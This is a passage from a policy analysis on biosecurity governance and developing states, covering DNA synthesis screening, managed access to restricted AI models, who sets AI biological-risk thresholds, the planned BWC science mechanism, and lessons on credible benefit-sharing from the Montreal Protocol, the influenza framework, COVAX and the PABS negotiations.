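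Recognising institutions would build on what suppliers already do. *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* describes an industry protocol under which members supply genes from regulated pathogens only to genuine laboratories that are "demonstrably engaged in legitimate research". Established universities can show this easily. A science ministry or national academy could nominate newer institutions for the register, and an outside body could visit a sample of them each year. A place on the register should shorten the customer check but not exempt the order from sequence screening, because a government could list a laboratory that is a front, and even a genuine laboratory can employ someone dangerous.

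A supplier can explain a refusal using a few broad categories, such as missing paperwork, an institution it can't verify, a licence problem, or a need for more information about the project. The customer then knows what to do next, and the supplier doesn't have to reveal how its software reached the result. Hindustan Times also calls for published review times and a way to appeal. For a vaccine institute, a refusal after three days may be better than six weeks without an answer, because the institute can then try another route.

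Some terms would have to come from governments. A Hindustan Times piece proposes that India use the 2027 BWC review conference to call for mutual recognition of trusted assessments, a common minimum standard, and help for developing states to meet it. Under mutual recognition, a supplier that passed an Indian assessment wouldn't also have to pass an American one. The US government would probably want to test the Indian assessors before agreeing. The piece also proposes that assessments expire and that the agency helping suppliers shouldn't grade them, which would make agreement easier.

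### How managed access to AI models works

Managed access, which some companies call trusted access, lets approved people use a model with fewer restrictions than the public version has. An applicant typically has to show who they are, where they work, what they want to do and how their institution controls dangerous materials. The company can log what approved users do and withdraw access if something looks wrong. Because the model stays on the company's servers, users can't copy it.

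OpenAI and Anthropic run access programmes that mainly suit institutions in rich countries. They may have admitted some researchers from developing countries, but neither company seems to publish figures by country. A negotiator could ask for the number of people who applied and the number accepted from each country. If Kenya has no users because nobody there applied, it needs a different remedy than if twenty people applied and were all rejected.

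One way to offer access is through the BWC. Cassidy Nelson, a speaker on a panel whose recommendations UNIDIR published, wants the planned cooperation mechanism to treat cloud computing and "secure API access credits" as assistance under Article X. An API lets a user's software send requests to a model on someone else's server. Nelson argues that this kind of assistance would spread modern biology more safely than shipping equipment or releasing the files that let anyone run a sensitive model. It would also be easy to count, which donors like.

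However, credits only pay for use, so they would not help a virologist whose questions are blocked by the public model's filter. To be of much use to her, the credits would have to come with approval for the less restricted model and help from someone at the company when the filter still blocked her questions. The agreement should also guarantee a level of capability instead of naming a product, since companies replace their models every few months.

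Managed access to specialised biological design tools could leave developing states worse off than they are now. Many of these tools are free to download, and the survey of AI-enabled biological tools that Chan and colleagues cite found no correlation between a tool's accessibility and capabilities that could aid misuse. If developers moved the riskier tools behind an application process, a scientist in Lagos who already used one would have to apply to keep using it. Approval would only restore the access she had before, after she had spent time applying, so presenting it as a benefit would be misleading.

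Geoffrey Otim, another of the UNIDIR panellists, proposes a framework that bases access to such tools on their risk and ensures that Global South regions can use the safeguarded versions. This could work if it gave access to people who have none now. The developer should also let existing users keep using the tools while it checks them, unless it has a specific reason to stop someone.

### What guaranteed places would cost in security

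Each additional user might misuse the model or let a thief into their account. As a hypothetical example, if a company with 2,000 approved users adds 200 from developing countries, and each new user poses the same risk as an existing one, the total risk rises by 10 percent. If the new users' accounts are three times as risky, perhaps because their universities have weaker computer security, it rises by 30 percent. Nobody outside the companies knows the starting risk, and even a small increase might be too much for a model that could help cause a catastrophe.

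The risk from sharing a model depends on who uses it as well as how many people do. Chan and colleagues think that experts in the relevant field mostly gain speed and help with problems, while people with basic university training may gain more than complete novices because they know enough to ask good questions and judge the answers. A senior virologist who already has the skills might therefore add less risk by using the model than someone with some biology training who stole her password. Chan and colleagues also warn that insiders can bypass the checks meant to stop outsiders, so approving someone once isn't enough.

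Stolen accounts are the easier problem to reduce. Two physical security keys for each of the 200 new users would cost about $20,000 at $50 a key. The donor could also pay for dedicated computers and for someone at each university to close the accounts of people who leave. Researchers at institutions that can't manage these measures could use the model under supervision at a regional centre, though they would have to travel and couldn't use it late at night.

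The company should reserve places for developing-country researchers, apply the same standard to everyone, and pay to help applicants meet it. A fixed quota for each country would be a mistake, because the company might have to approve someone it had doubts about to fill a place. If reserved places remained empty after a year, the company should have to publish the reasons, so that it could not announce 200 places and fill none of them without explanation.

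A company also can't guarantee that its own government will let foreign researchers keep their places. After the 2026 export ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, any foreign ministry will want to know what happens to its researchers' work if the US government cuts off access again. The company could at least promise the researchers time to export their results where the law allows, and help moving to another model.

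Negotiating for access to restricted models may not be worthwhile for every country. Many scientists work on crops, dengue or tuberculosis, and filters may rarely block their requests. Before negotiating, a science ministry could ask thirty of its researchers to record every refusal they get from the public version for a month. If there are only a few, the ministry would probably be better off asking for free subscriptions and training.

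### Biological data

Databases can have managed access too. A researcher applies and a committee checks the purpose. If the committee approves, the researcher either downloads the records or has the database's operators run the analysis on their own computers. Developers of biological AI models may want more datasets to work this way, because people can use data on dangerous viruses to restore abilities that a developer left out of a model.

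Managed access has some appeal for developing states that supply data. GISAID, a database heavily used to share COVID-19 virus sequences, requires users to identify themselves and credit the contributing laboratories. That gives a laboratory in Botswana some protection against others using its sequences in a paper without acknowledgement. But some scientists have complained that GISAID cut off their access without a clear explanation, so applicants here too need to be given reasons for decisions and a way to appeal them.

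Restrictions on data can also exclude whole countries. In April 2025 the US National Institutes of Health barred institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from its controlled-access databases, which mostly hold human genetic and health data. Researchers at those institutions cannot get access through an application, however legitimate their work is.

Pathogen data raises a further problem because the country may have supplied the records itself. Its laboratories should keep access to everything they contributed, even if the database later restricts it for others. They could also ask for access to any restricted model trained with their data, although a single country's share of the training data may be tiny, and the developer will point this out. The PABS talks cover some of the same issues, and health ministries would be reluctant to accept an AI agreement that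 gave contributors less than they expect from those talks.

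## Giving developing states a role in setting thresholds

Scientists have to apply for managed access to a model only after someone has decided that its abilities are dangerous enough to restrict. That decision depends on a threshold, the level of capability or risk at which a safeguard or restriction applies. Developing states set very few of the thresholds that affect their laboratories. A company or donor government could offer them a part in setting thresholds, and a foreign ministry may value that more than free software.

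### Who sets the thresholds now

AI companies set their own thresholds for their models' biological capabilities. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches High if it could meaningfully help a novice with basic relevant training to create a known biological threat. It reaches Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. An internal group advises OpenAI's leadership, which decides whether a model has reached either level. Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds are set at roughly the same levels, and Anthropic also judges its own models.

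The European Union sets thresholds partly by law. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task, poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a number the European Commission can change. Companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice that independent experts drafted for the Commission. Under the code, each company defines its own risk tiers, including tiers for biological weapons, and explains which risks it considers acceptable. So even in the EU, the company proposes the biology threshold, although the Commission's AI Office can challenge it.

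Synthesis screening has a length threshold, which the new US policy sets at 50 nucleotides. Whether a match counts as a sequence of concern depends on government lists of pathogens and toxins, and on databases that organisations such as SecureDNA maintain. The Australia Group, the forum of supplier states, agrees a common list for export licences. Its members include Argentina, India and Mexico, so a few developing states help to write that list.

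Setting a threshold means deciding which harms count, how to test for them, what result is too high and what safeguard follows. Developing states may have most to add on which harms count. A fungus that destroyed a rice harvest might kill few people directly and still be a catastrophe for Bangladesh, but a company in California could easily give it less weight than a human virus.

### A rule for deciding when to restrict

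Governments can agree about the danger and still want different thresholds. A simple rule helps to explain why. It tells a government to restrict a capability when:

> added chance of misuse × loss if it happens > benefit forgone

The added chance is how much more likely an attack becomes in a year if the capability stays open. The benefit forgone is what honest users would lose over the same year if it were restricted, such as faster vaccine work. The threshold is the benefit forgone divided by the loss from an attack, and the capability should be restricted once the added chance exceeds it.

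Suppose a company is considering a filter on advanced virology questions. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Illustrative figures | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | Most of its virologists have vetted access | Frequent dengue outbreaks and no vetted access |
| Added chance of an attack in a year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Loss to the state from an attack | $500 billion | $500 billion |
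| Expected loss a year | $50 million | $50 million |
| Benefit forgone a year | $20 million | $80 million |
| What the rule recommends | Restrict | Don't restrict |
| Added chance at which it would restrict | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 6,250 |

The two governments would disagree about any model whose added chance fell between 1 in 25,000 and 1 in 6,250. If the company gave State B's scientists vetted access and this restored three-quarters of the benefit, State B would forgo only $20 million and would want the same threshold as State A. This ignores any risk from the newly approved users. An access programme can therefore lead a government to accept a stricter threshold without changing its estimate of the danger.

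In practice, nobody knows the added chance to within a factor of ten. Both states would restrict if it were 1 in 1,000, but neither would if it were 1 in 100,000. A government might therefore gain more from being able to question the evidence of danger than from proving exactly how much its own laboratories would lose.

The choice of units also matters, because some economic methods value a life partly by what people earn, so an epidemic in Malawi would count for less than the same epidemic in Norway. A government could reasonably ask for a count of deaths instead. The rule also gives no extra weight to disasters from which a country might never recover, so a cautious government would set its threshold lower.

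### Losses that cross borders

State B's calculation leaves out the losses in other countries, to which a virus would spread. If the worldwide loss were $10 trillion, the expected loss would be $1 billion a year. The filter would then be worth having even if all countries together gave up $600 million of benefits, and even though State B would be $30 million a year worse off.

State A can't settle the matter with its own figures either, because they omit State B's lost research, some of which might have produced a vaccine that State A would use.

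In this example, other countries could pay State B more than $30 million a year and still be better off, which supports attaching a benefit offer to a restriction. But the parties would first have to agree on the numbers. State B has a reason to exaggerate its losses, and a company has a reason to understate its product's danger. A body that heard from both and could check their claims would probably make a better decision than either would alone.

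### From being informed to holding a veto

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on involving residents in urban renewal, published an eight-rung ladder of citizen participation, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. She classed informing and consulting people as tokenism, because officials remain free to ignore what they hear. She took a similar view of giving residents a few seats on a board where the other members can outvote them. In her account, power starts to shift when officials and residents agree to share decisions, and it shifts further when residents have a veto or most of the votes.

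Arnstein wrote about city government, but her ladder is easy to adapt to threshold-setting. A company informs governments when it publishes a threshold, and consults them when it asks for comments that it may disregard. A government with a seat can send a representative who sees the papers and joins the discussion. If the government also has a vote, its representative helps make the decision but can be outvoted. A government with a veto can block any decision.

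The ladder does not measure how much power the body has. A veto over non-binding advice may give a state less influence than being consulted by a company that is willing to change its filter. The table therefore has one column for the rung on the ladder and another for the body's power.

| Body | What a developing state has | What the body can do |
|---|---|---|
| International network of AI safety institutes | A seat for a few members; others can read what it publishes | Run joint tests and compare methods |
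| International AI Safety Report | Consultation for states that nominate an adviser; others can read it | Summarise the evidence, without recommending policy |
| UN scientific panel on AI | A vote in the General Assembly on who sits on it, but no government seats | Publish assessments |
| UN global dialogue on AI governance | A seat for every government | Discuss |
| Planned BWC science and technology mechanism | A seat for one expert from every party, in a group that works by consensus | Advise BWC parties |

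None of these bodies can set a threshold or make a company comply with one. The network comes closest to the work of setting thresholds because its members jointly test frontier models, as *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) notes. Kenya was the only developing state among its ten founding members. About 30 countries, including Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria, nominated advisers to the first International AI Safety Report, but the report's independent writers had the final say over the text.

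The UN panel's 40 members serve as individuals. The General Assembly resolution that created the panel and the dialogue limits both to non-military matters, so some governments may object if either takes up biological weapons. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in their report for the World Internet Conference, want the UN to be at the centre of global AI governance. This would suit many developing states, but the US government has rejected international management of AI, and several of the companies whose thresholds matter most are American.

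*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) argues that developing countries should help create agreements from the start instead of signing them after others have written the text. That seems right, but early involvement doesn't guarantee support. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped negotiate the Council of Europe's AI convention, but none had signed it by July 2025. Their reasons may have been unrelated to how much influence they had.

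### The planned BWC mechanism

The BWC's planned mechanism would be open to more developing states than the network of institutes is, and it would deal directly with biology. Under the *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), each party could nominate one expert to a Review Group that would meet for four days a year. A smaller Reporting Committee would then study the same topics and write a report with findings and recommendations. Both would adopt their texts by consensus but include minority views, so an expert from Ghana could record a disagreement without blocking the report. Temporary working groups could take up narrower questions.

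The draft rules out giving the mechanism any authority over policy. The mechanism could still report to governments that, for example, a company's threshold overlooked crop diseases or a popular test was a poor measure of laboratory skill. A government that regulates AI companies might find such a conclusion awkward to ignore if its own expert had agreed with it.

Negotiators have since revised the plan. In February 2026 they settled on a committee of "up to 25" members, according to CBW Events' *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026). In August some delegations wanted its reports to go only to the review conference, which meets every five years. Britain objected that saving up five annual reports would undermine the advice. The working group then agreed that the Review Group would report to the parties every year and that the conference would get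 a compilation.

It is less clear who would fill the 25 seats. CBW Events has pointed out that regional groups matter for geographical balance and that the BWC has only three of them. The one built around the Non-Aligned Movement contains well over half of the parties. If the three groups took equal shares, that group would get eight or nine seats, so a committee could appear geographically balanced and still have relatively few members from developing states.

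### Niger's amendment

On 18 August 2026, Niger asked for a change to the draft, which said that the mechanism's experts would be chosen "with due reflection of equitable geographic distribution". Niger wanted it to say "reflecting equitable geographical representation". According to the United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*, an automatic transcript, Niger explained that "due reflection" promised only a best effort, whereas it wanted an actual outcome.

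South Africa, Panama, Algeria, Thailand and Iran supported the word "representation", and Cuba said the proposal made sense. The United States asked to delete all the disputed wording, which also covered gender balance, and gave no reason in that exchange. When the chair asked whether the United States could join the consensus, it said it could not.

Support for Niger was a little weaker than this suggests. Most speakers took the floor before Niger explained the second half of its amendment, and China endorsed a version that kept "due reflection". The speakers clearly wanted a reference to geography, but fewer of them had committed to a guaranteed result.

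Even Niger's wording would not ensure that governments' positions are represented, because the experts are supposed to serve as individuals. A Nigerian virologist on the committee could disagree with Nigeria's government, and should be free to. A government that wants its own position heard needs a diplomat present when the parties discuss the committee's report.

### The trial in Trieste

Scientists have already simulated a committee of this kind on AI. The InterAcademy Partnership's *Exploring possible impact of AI on Biosecurity and International Cooperation* (2024) describes a two-day exercise in Trieste in February 2024, with 38 participants from 32 countries. The Partnership, a network of science academies, ran it with the US National Academies. An online meeting in November 2023 had simulated the larger, open group. The vice-chairs came from Uganda, Trinidad and Tobago, Switzerland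 and the United States, and the rapporteurs included scientists from Iran and Argentina.

Participants discussed how AI might help or harm biotechnology, international cooperation and security. They identified AI-enabled protein design as immediately relevant to the BWC and thought a temporary working group should examine it. They also worried that attention to AI could distract governments from older and more likely biological threats.

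Their discussion of inequality illustrates what a mixed group can add. Participants suggested that AI tools could narrow the gap between richer and poorer countries, but warned that they could also widen it, since using them well takes money and expertise. The report explains that the more hopeful discussion had considered only access to the tools, not the cost of adopting and maintaining them.

Participants informally endorsed the report, so scientists from countries whose governments are hostile to each other can apparently agree on a description of AI's risks and benefits in two days. But they did not try to make recommendations and were not acting on instructions from their governments. The organisers chose whom to invite and also judged the trial a success. Agreeing that protein design deserves attention is much easier than agreeing on the test score at which a company must restrict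 it.

### Obstacles to a useful role

Companies keep some test results secret because details of what a model got right could help an attacker. To question a threshold, a government only needs to know what the test measured, who ran it, how the model compared with experts and how confident the testers were. Anthropic published some of this for its virology test. For the rest, a company could let a few vetted experts read the full results on its premises and tell the other members whether they support the conclusion. Developing states would have more reason to trust that answer if one of the experts came from a developing country.

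Developing states may find it hard to recruit people who can judge biology tests. Okolo and Raji report that many universities in these countries lack advanced computing and specialised teachers, and that companies in richer countries attract their AI researchers with better pay. The judges also have to know enough virology to spot a bad question. A programme that trains one such person per country is fragile, because an AI company might well hire that person away.

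One-person delegations have trouble following the negotiations. Besides the formal sessions, the chair held informal talks roughly every month between February and August, according to CBW Events. Sponsorship for a week in Geneva does little for a ministry with nobody to follow the subject the rest of the year. Neighbouring governments could share an expert to follow AI, but each would still have to decide its own position.

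Consensus is slow, and it lets delegations withhold agreement on one passage to win another, as Russia did in August when it declined to confirm several passages until others accepted a separate paragraph. The chair warned that some decisions might not take effect until the 2032 review conference unless the 2027 conference could carry them out immediately. Cassidy Nelson, one of the UNIDIR panellists, points out that AI models change in weeks while diplomatic cycles take years. She wants the parties to name AI and the life sciences as the mechanism's first theme when they create it, so that it doesn't spend a year choosing one. This would help, but the mechanism still could not decide whether a company should release a model next month.

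A company could also ignore the mechanism's advice. Geoffrey Otim's proposed framework for biological design tools would include shared "red-zone definitions". These would presumably describe what no tool should help anyone do, and companies could copy them into their own thresholds. The companies' home governments would have to require them to do so, or at least to respond to the advice in writing.

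Some of the experts may have ties to those companies. Under the 2025 draft, members would come from industry as well as universities, and in August many delegations wanted them to declare conflicts of interest. The chair asked whether the scientist or the nominating government would be to blame for a false declaration. India suggested making declarations voluntary so that they wouldn't be used as a pretext for disqualifying people. That might avoid a dispute among the delegations in Geneva, but a compulsory, public declaration would be better for a body that judges AI companies. An expert who has worked for such a company could still be useful, as long as the connection is public.

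### Whether to offer a vote

A group of AI companies and governments could set up a joint board on biology thresholds and give developing states votes on it. The argument for this is that these states bear part of the burden of every restriction, and advice is easy to ignore. If the other members need their votes, they have a reason to offer something in return, such as vetted access for dengue researchers. Governments may also carry out a rule more willingly if they helped to make it. This is plausible, but there seems to be no direct test of it for AI biosecurity measures.

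There are also serious arguments against giving developing states this role. Members might vote on thresholds they don't understand or trade their votes for concessions on sanctions. A government with a secret weapons programme could use its seat to weaken a safeguard or to learn what the tests had found. If each member considered only the benefits it would lose from a restriction, a majority could keep a capability available while people elsewhere faced most of the danger. Conversely, a government whose scientists rarely use these models might support a very strict threshold because it would lose almost nothing.

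These objections are strongest when the decision is urgent and concerns a particular model. The company and its regulator should be able to restrict a model the same day, then explain the decision to the board within, say, 30 days. The board could vote on less urgent questions, such as which harms count, what evidence companies must supply, who gets vetted access and when a restriction comes up for review. Without a review date, an emergency restriction could easily become permanent.

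Developing states' influence would depend heavily on how many votes they held. On a board of 15 that needed a two-thirds majority, ten votes would pass a decision, so the other members could always outvote five from developing states. Six members from developing states could block a decision, but only if they all voted together. Six seats are probably the most that AI companies would accept, and they would give developing states a real share of the power. A veto for each state would go too far, since one government could then prevent the board from ever tightening a threshold.

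### What a useful seat would cost

The 2025 draft of the BWC mechanism would pay for Reporting Committee members to take part, from the contributions that all parties owe. It also calls for three full-time staff. It includes no similar funding for the experts in the larger Review Group, so a poor country might have to pay for its experts' travel to Geneva or rely on a sponsor.

Travel is a small part of what an expert needs. The International Science Council's *Science and technology BWC* (2025) expects the mechanism to monitor new developments and look ahead to future ones, which takes work between meetings. The budget below is for one expert serving on both bodies for a three-year term. The amounts are assumptions, and salaries in particular vary widely between countries.

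| Item | Three-year cost |
|---|---|
| Half of a senior scientist's time | $60,000 |
| A full-time analyst | $45,000 |
| Three trips to Geneva a year, at $4,000 each | $36,000 |
| A placement at an AI testing institute, with later refresher visits | $30,000 |
| Use of AI models and a secure computer | $20,000 |
| Meetings with ministries and laboratories at home | $15,000 |
| **Total** | **$206,000** |

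A donor that paid only for the trips would cover less than a fifth of this. The expert would arrive in Geneva without having tested a model or asked anyone at home what a lower threshold would cost them. Eight neighbouring countries could share the analyst and the model accounts and save about $57,000 each, but the analyst could give each expert little help when all eight needed a briefing in the same week.

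The money should go to an institution in the expert's own country, such as a university or science academy, for the full term. If a company paid the expert directly, other members would question the expert's independence. A company could instead contribute to a common fund that it does not control, and give the expert the same access to its models and test results as it gives the other members.

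## Making a promised benefit credible

An offer's value to a ministry depends partly on whether officials believe it will be kept. They may want three years' funding for an expert, or reserved places on a restricted AI model, and still doubt that either will arrive, especially after the American aid cuts.

### When a state gains by accepting

A state gains from accepting a measure if:

> benefit × perceived chance of delivery > cost of the measure

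The burden of a measure on a state includes only what the state could avoid by refusing it. A company's filter on its own model doesn't count, because the filter will be there whether or not the state agrees. If the measure also protects the state's own people, the value of that protection is subtracted from the burden.

Suppose a sponsor asks a country to pass a synthesis screening law that would cost it $2 million a year in inspectors, staff time and delayed orders. In return, the sponsor promises laboratory support worth $5 million a year. The finance minister thinks the promise has a 30 percent chance of being kept, so she values it at $1.5 million, which is less than the law would cost, and she should refuse. The sponsor may be baffled, since it thinks it has offered two and a half times the cost.

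She would accept if the benefit rose above about $6.7 million, if the cost fell below $1.5 million, or if she came to think the chance of delivery was better than 40 percent. Raising the benefit, the option sponsors tend to think of, costs more and may make the promise harder to believe. Paying some of the benefit early could be cheaper. If the sponsor handed over $1.25 million of each year's support in advance, and the remaining $3.75 million still had a 30 percent chance of being delivered, the offer would be worth about $2.4 million to her. The total would stay the same, but the sponsor would risk the government taking the money and not enforcing the law.

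A promise that must be renewed each year loses value quickly. If the minister sees an 80 percent chance each year that the sponsor will pay, and expects no further payments after the first missed one, she should expect about 2.7 years of support out of five, even though the law would remain in force for all five.

### Linking issues and paying for consent

Article X is an example of issue linkage, in which negotiators settle two subjects together so that a government that loses on one can gain on the other. A side payment is money or another benefit that one party gives another in return for its agreement.

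There is some evidence that linkage helps governments reach agreement. In *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (2012), Paul Poast compared European alliance negotiations between 1860 and 1945, including ones that failed. Negotiations in which one side also offered a trade deal were substantially more likely to succeed than similar ones without such an offer. However, governments may have made these offers mainly when talks were already going well, which his matching method can't fully rule out.

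Christina Davis studied American trade talks with Japan and Europe from 1970 to 1999 in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage* (2004). Japan and Europe were more likely to open their farm markets when the talks formally tied agriculture to industrial goods. In her account, the formal tie made the link credible, which gave industrial exporters a reason to push their own governments for concessions on farming. An informal understanding that laboratory funding will follow a screening law might not give anyone the same reason to push for the law.

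The most encouraging side payment is probably the fund under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. China and India stayed out of the treaty at first, partly because substitutes would cost them more. In 1990 the parties created the fund to cover developing countries' extra costs, with $160 million for three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. Both had joined by 1992. Developed and developing countries have seven seats each on the committee that runs the fund, and when the committee votes, a decision needs a majority of both groups. The treaty also states that developing countries' ability to comply will depend on the money. Countries had a reason to join apart from the fund, because the treaty restricts trade in these chemicals with outsiders.

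### Peaceful nuclear cooperation

Article X takes its main promise almost word for word from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections. All parties undertook to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful nuclear energy. Like Article X, this undertaking is legally binding but sets no amount or date, so it is hard to show that any supplier has broken it.

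A good deal of help has arrived anyway. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs a technical cooperation programme that supports work such as radiotherapy, crop breeding and pest control. The programme's main fund relies on voluntary contributions, but the agency sets an annual target, recently around €90 million, tells each member its suggested share and publishes who has paid. Members usually pay most of the target. Voluntary contributions can therefore be fairly dependable when everyone can see who hasn't paid their share.

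India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and the main nuclear exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten their controls. In 2008 the group exempted India, which has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, from its rule against selling nuclear technology to states without full inspections. Countries that had accepted the treaty's limits could fairly ask what they had gained by it. Sponsors of AI biosecurity measures would create the same resentment if they gave a strategically useful country the benefits without the obligations.

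The NPT also promised non-nuclear states the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which some engineers then hoped to use for digging canals and harbours. No state ever received these benefits, because governments lost interest in the technology. This is another reason for an AI company to guarantee a level of capability instead of access to a named model.

Delivering a benefit can also increase the danger it was meant to reduce. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) found that states receiving IAEA assistance related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Governments that already wanted weapons may have asked for more of this help. Even so, the finding is a reason to prefer benefits such as diagnostic laboratories over unrestricted biology models.

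### Indonesia and the influenza framework

In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sending virus samples to WHO's laboratory network. By then it had more human deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country. Its officials had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain that WHO's network had passed on without asking them, and they expected that Indonesians couldn't afford the vaccine. Critics replied that withholding samples endangered everyone, including Indonesians, because laboratories need recent viruses to keep tests and vaccines up to date.

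WHO members eventually responded with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework of 2011. The framework is not a treaty, but under it, WHO signs binding contracts with companies that receive pandemic flu viruses from the network. A vaccine maker chooses from a list of commitments, such as donating at least 10 percent of its pandemic vaccine as it is produced or reserving at least 10 percent at affordable prices. Companies that use the network also pay WHO a total of $28 million a year, which was about half the network's running costs when members set the sum.

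Companies have largely made their annual payments, which came to more than $200 million in the first decade. Most of the money went to preparing developing countries for a pandemic. By the early 2020s WHO also had contracts for an estimated 400 million or more doses of vaccine, but these are untested because there has been no flu pandemic since 2011. Governments can judge from regular payments whether companies keep their word, which they can't do with a promise that only takes effect in a catastrophe.

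Indonesia had leverage because vaccine makers needed its virus samples and could not easily get them elsewhere. A country with no DNA suppliers has much less to withhold when someone asks it to pass a screening law. Companies can also now design a vaccine from a genetic sequence without handling the virus, which weakens a bargain based on physical samples.

### COVAX

WHO, the vaccine alliance Gavi and their partners set up COVAX in 2020 to buy COVID-19 vaccines for the world and share them fairly. It aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, and donors were to pay for those going to 92 poorer economies. It delivered fewer than 1 billion by that date, and nearly 2 billion by the time it closed at the end of 2023.

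COVAX had contracts with manufacturers, but rich countries had signed theirs earlier, while COVAX was still raising money. It also depended heavily on one producer, the Serum Institute of India, and India restricted vaccine exports in the spring of 2021 during its own devastating wave of infections. Many donated doses later arrived at short notice and close to their expiry dates.

Gavi estimates that COVAX prevented at least 2.7 million deaths in the poorer economies. But a dose delivered in early 2021 did much more good than one delivered in 2023, when most people had already had the virus. A sponsor that counts what it delivers but ignores when will overstate how much the recipient gained. India's restrictions created the same problem for recipients as the 2026 American export ban on Anthropic's models.

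### What the PABS system would exchange

The pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) system would extend the influenza bargain to other pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and would cover genetic sequences as well as samples. Countries would quickly share both, and in return would receive vaccines, treatments, tests and annual payments, and perhaps training and manufacturing licences.

WHO members adopted the main terms in May 2025 as part of the Pandemic Agreement ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025). In a pandemic, a binding contract would require each participating manufacturer to give WHO rapid access to a target of 20 percent of its real-time production. The manufacturer would have to donate at least 10 percent of its production and reserve the rest of WHO's share at affordable prices. WHO would distribute the products according to risk and need.

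The table shows what WHO would receive from one billion doses of vaccine if every producer took part, and what it would receive if the participating companies made only 60 percent of the doses.

| | Every producer takes part | Producers of 60 percent take part |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum donation | 100 million doses | 60 million doses |
| Further doses at affordable prices, if companies meet the target | 100 million | 60 million |
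| **Total for WHO** | **200 million** | **120 million** |
| People vaccinated, at two doses each | 100 million | 60 million |

Even the larger total would cover only about one in fifteen people in Africa, with none left for anyone else. Someone would also have to buy the reserved doses, which would cost $500 million at an assumed $5 each. But "real-time" delivery would be valuable. If factories made the billion doses evenly over ten months, WHO would receive 20 million in the first month, a stage at which COVAX was still waiting for doses.

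The agreement gives countries some protection, because all parts of the PABS system must come into operation at the same time. Countries would not have to start sharing while companies were still negotiating.

Other parts are weaker. Negotiators have yet to define "participating manufacturer", so nobody knows how many companies the duty would cover. The parties only "recognize the importance" of keeping emergency trade measures targeted and temporary, which might not have stopped India's export ban in 2021. The committee that will oversee the agreement can make recommendations but cannot punish anyone, and disputes go to arbitration only if both sides consent. The United States, home to several large vaccine makers, announced in January 2025 that it would leave WHO and stop negotiating the agreement. Developing states will therefore depend heavily on the contracts with manufacturers.

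### The dispute over contracts

Governments disagree about how much of those contracts to settle in the PABS annex itself. They could attach complete standard contracts, or list minimum terms and let WHO negotiate with each company later (Buder 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). More than 80 states, many of them African, submitted draft contracts in December 2025. Guyana wants standardized contracts to be the legal foundation of the system, according to Third World Network, an advocacy group that follows the talks.

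Complete contracts would let a parliament see what its country would get before ratifying. They could also deter companies from signing, and a maker of test kits may need different terms from a vaccine maker. Minimum terms are more flexible, but developing states would have to commit before knowing what WHO could get from the companies. A standard contract with a few alternatives, like the list in the influenza framework, could largely meet both concerns.

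### Anonymous access to sequences

Developed countries want to let people use genetic sequences anonymously, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Scientists are used to downloading sequences freely, and delays during an outbreak kill people. But South Centre, a think tank run by developing countries, objects in *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System* (2026) that without registration nobody can tell who used a sequence, for what purpose, or whether they owe anything in return.

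Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, doubts that registration would give developing states much leverage. A company can often get the same pathogen or sequence from another source, and proving which copy it used may be impractical. Restrictions could also slow scientific work that everyone needs. Love, who works for an access-to-medicines non-profit, proposes enforcing the duty when a company seeks approval to sell a product, so that the sequence's origin would no longer matter.

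Speaking for its WHO region in November, Pakistan rejected the idea that controlling access to sequences is pointless if they are available elsewhere. It argued that finding a sequence somewhere is different from getting it promptly, lawfully and traceably, and that countries will share with confidence when they can see what they will get in return (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

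Love is probably right that registration alone would miss some companies, because a company needs only one copy from outside the system. But his own proposal relies on governments with large markets. A vaccine maker could afford to lose sales in Malawi but not in the European Union, so the EU would have to make sharing doses a condition of approval. Developing states would then depend on the goodwill of European regulators. They could ask for both registration and a condition on sale, since either could catch companies that the other missed.

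The Africa Group and the EU have each proposed a model for the system. Both include binding contracts, a WHO-coordinated laboratory network, and existing sequence databases. They differ on where samples and data would be held and when a user's obligations would begin. In the African model, countries or regions would keep their pathogens and data. A manufacturer would have to accept the local terms of access and sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO before using the pathogens or data.

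Scientists already differ in how openly they share genetic sequences. Health Policy Watch's *Despite Delays, Negotiations Over Critical PABS Annex to WHO Pandemic Treaty* describes how researchers used the same database to release a Bundibugyo Ebola sequence with restrictions and a hantavirus sequence without any. It concludes that no single set of rules could cover every database. The annex may have to require a few common features, such as a permanent identifier for each sequence, and let databases differ in other ways.

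### Who has to act first

At the September 2026 talks, many countries, particularly developed ones, wanted governments to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential. Others wanted to assess the risk first, because a laboratory might find a new virus in remote wildlife that posed no immediate threat to people. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that countries had still not agreed whether sharing would be a legal duty.

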